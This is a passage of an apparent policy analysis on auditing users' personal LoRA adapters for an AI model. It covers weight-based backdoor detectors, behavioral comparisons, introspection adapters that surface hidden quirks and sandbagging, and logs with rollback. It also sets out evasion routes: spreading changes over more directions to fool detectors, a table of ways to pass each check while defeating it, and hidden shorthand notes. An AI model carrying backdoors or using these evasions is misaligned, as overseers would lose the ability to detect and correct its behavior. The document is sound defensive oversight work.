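An inspector who could recognize a bad adapter from its weights alone would avoid the privacy problem. Two studies suggest this may be possible. Han, Neri and colleagues (*W2T*, 2026) predicted an adapter's attributes and performance from its weights, after converting all the equivalent ways of writing $BA$ into one standard form. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, 2026) calculated five statistics, such as the share of the weight change that lies in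 its strongest direction, for each of four attention matrices in a single layer. For each of three model families, their detector correctly classified all 100 new adapters, of which 50 were clean and 50 backdoored.

These samples are too small for perfect scores to rule out frequent errors. By the same formula as before, no false alarms among 50 clean adapters gives an upper limit of 5.8% on the false alarm rate, or 580,000 false alarms a night for the assistant. The detector also needed 500 labeled adapters for each model family, and the test set used the same two triggers as those examples. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume that attackers don't know about the detector. An attacker who knew about it could try to spread the change over more directions.

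Other results suggest that weight screening is fragile even without such an attacker. One statistic in Lelle's study separated clean from backdoored adapters perfectly on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, but scored 0.65 on the 7-billion-parameter version, where guessing would score 0.5. A threshold set for rank-16 adapters missed every backdoored adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter at rank 32. Lelle's behavioral test, which compares answers across a set of varied prompts, worked on the larger model without adjustment, but was weaker when none of the prompts resembled the trigger.

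*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) compared backdoor detection after full fine-tuning and in LoRA adapters. The backdoor made a small Gemma model write code that sent web requests to the wrong address. A script summarized each weight change on one page, and an AI reviewer, GPT-6 Astra, read the page and looked for anything the fine-tuning wasn't supposed to do. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models after full fine-tuning but none of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters. Half of the page describes a feedforward block, which these adapters don't change because they modify only attention matrices. The assistant's adapters have the same design, so this method would probably be useless on them, though another method might work.

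The reviewer did much better with evidence from running the models. The base and the adapted model each read six ordinary tasks with their correct answers, and a script listed the tokens that the adapter had made more likely. Using these lists, the reviewer flagged 41 of the 48 backdoored adapters and one of 48 clean ones. None of the tasks contained the trigger, but the backdoor still affected normal behavior a little. Where the correct address ended in "test", backdoored models also raised the probability of "invalid", the ending that the backdoor substitutes.

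This check takes little enough compute to run on every adapter. If the six tasks come to 600 tokens, reading them takes about 8.4 × 10¹³ FLOP on the assistant's 70-billion-parameter model, or 3% of one user's nightly training. The provider would need to run the base model on them only once. The AI reviewer uses more compute, since Bulut's median request had 8,500 tokens, almost as many as a user's adapter trains on in a night. Personal adapters would also be harder to judge than Bulut's requests, because every adapter changes something and a reviewer would need to know what its user wanted.

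Sometimes the weights are the only evidence an inspector can use. For example, platforms that host image-model adapters need to find those trained on child sexual abuse material without generating any images. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) describes a method that uses the strongest direction of each layer's update. *Evaluation without Generation* (2026) cautions that capability doesn't depend on the adapter alone, and that screening uploads one by one doesn't cover combined or merged adapters.

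### Making the model describe its own adapter

Personal adapters all share a base, which helps auditors. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned many copies of one model, Llama-3.3-70B, to have known quirks, such as playing down fire risks. They then trained a single extra adapter that, when attached to any of these copies, makes it describe its quirk in plain words. A provider could train such an adapter once and attach it to every user's assistant while asking it a few questions.

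Researchers tested the introspection adapter on 56 models that other researchers had given a hidden behavior and trained not to confess. An AI investigator using the adapter, allowed ten guesses per model, identified the behavior 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next best tool. The adapter also makes false claims. On models that weren't deliberately underperforming, 15.8% of its answers still claimed some form of deliberate underperformance, compared with 33% on two models that were. For one model that had learned dozens of behaviors that served a single hidden goal, the adapter reported 16 of 52 behaviors and never mentioned the goal.

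At this accuracy, a report isn't enough to clear an adapter, but it could make human approval more meaningful. A user could read two sentences about what last night's adapter seems to have learned and reject the adapter if what they describe is wrong or unwelcome. This would help most with mistakes that users dislike, since someone who enjoys being flattered may approve an adapter that has learned to flatter them.

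### Logs and rollback

Logging the text behind each update takes far less storage than keeping old adapters. Keeping 30 nights of adapters for every user takes about 12.6 petabytes, but the text for each update is only about 40 kilobytes, a thousandth of the adapter's size. If the provider saves that text with the training settings and random seed, it can rebuild any past adapter almost exactly. Gwern's design centers on a log of this kind, so that the owner can retrain the model at any time. To protect privacy, the user could hold the log and the regulator only a hash of each entry, which would reveal any later tampering without revealing the conversations.

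A provider could meet all these requirements without supervising anything. One engineer can approve the nightly schedule, nobody has to read the logs, and restoring last night's version doesn't help if the fault is a month old. Rollback needs a trigger, such as a failed test or a jump in drift, and it has to cover the training history as well as the adapter. The ban on pooling also has to cover training the next base model on answers from adapted assistants.

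### Combining the conditions

| Condition | What a pass verifies | How a provider could pass and defeat the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| No trained parameters after release | Inspectors found no newer trained file | Let the assistant keep notes in a shorthand that only it can use |
| Base hash matches | The base file is unchanged | Put every change in the adapters |
| Adapter under a size cap | The file is small and holds a limited number of facts | Use a tiny adapter to bring out what a strong base already contains |
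| Drift under a limit | Outputs are close to the base's on the reference prompts | Train the adapter to stay close on those prompts only |
| Random sample passes its tests | Failures that the tests can detect are not common | Leave rare failures among the 99.97% that nobody tested |
| Weight screening | The adapter doesn't resemble known bad ones | Spread the change over more directions |
| Human approval | Somebody agreed | Ask for approval of a schedule or of numbers nobody can read |
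| Logs and rollback | The history is intact and an older version exists | Never read the logs, or restore a version with the same fault |
| No pooling | One user's data went into the adapter | Train the next base on adapted answers |

The base hash and the size cap are easy enough to require from everyone, but they are weak grounds for an exemption because they show so little about how an adapter behaves. A process exemption that includes behavioral tests seems the most defensible. The provider would run a quick output comparison on every adapter, investigate the most suspicious ones in depth, and load the base model without an adapter for any user whose adapter fails.

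A regulator could also start by exempting only the first 10,000 users' adapters, see what the audits miss, and raise the number as the tests improve. The same 3,000 clean tests that could leave 10,000 bad adapters undetected among ten million could leave only about 8 among 10,000, because they cover almost a third of the smaller group. For ten million users, updating adapters monthly instead of nightly would cut the number to check from 3.65 billion a year to 120 million, and most users probably wouldn't notice the difference.
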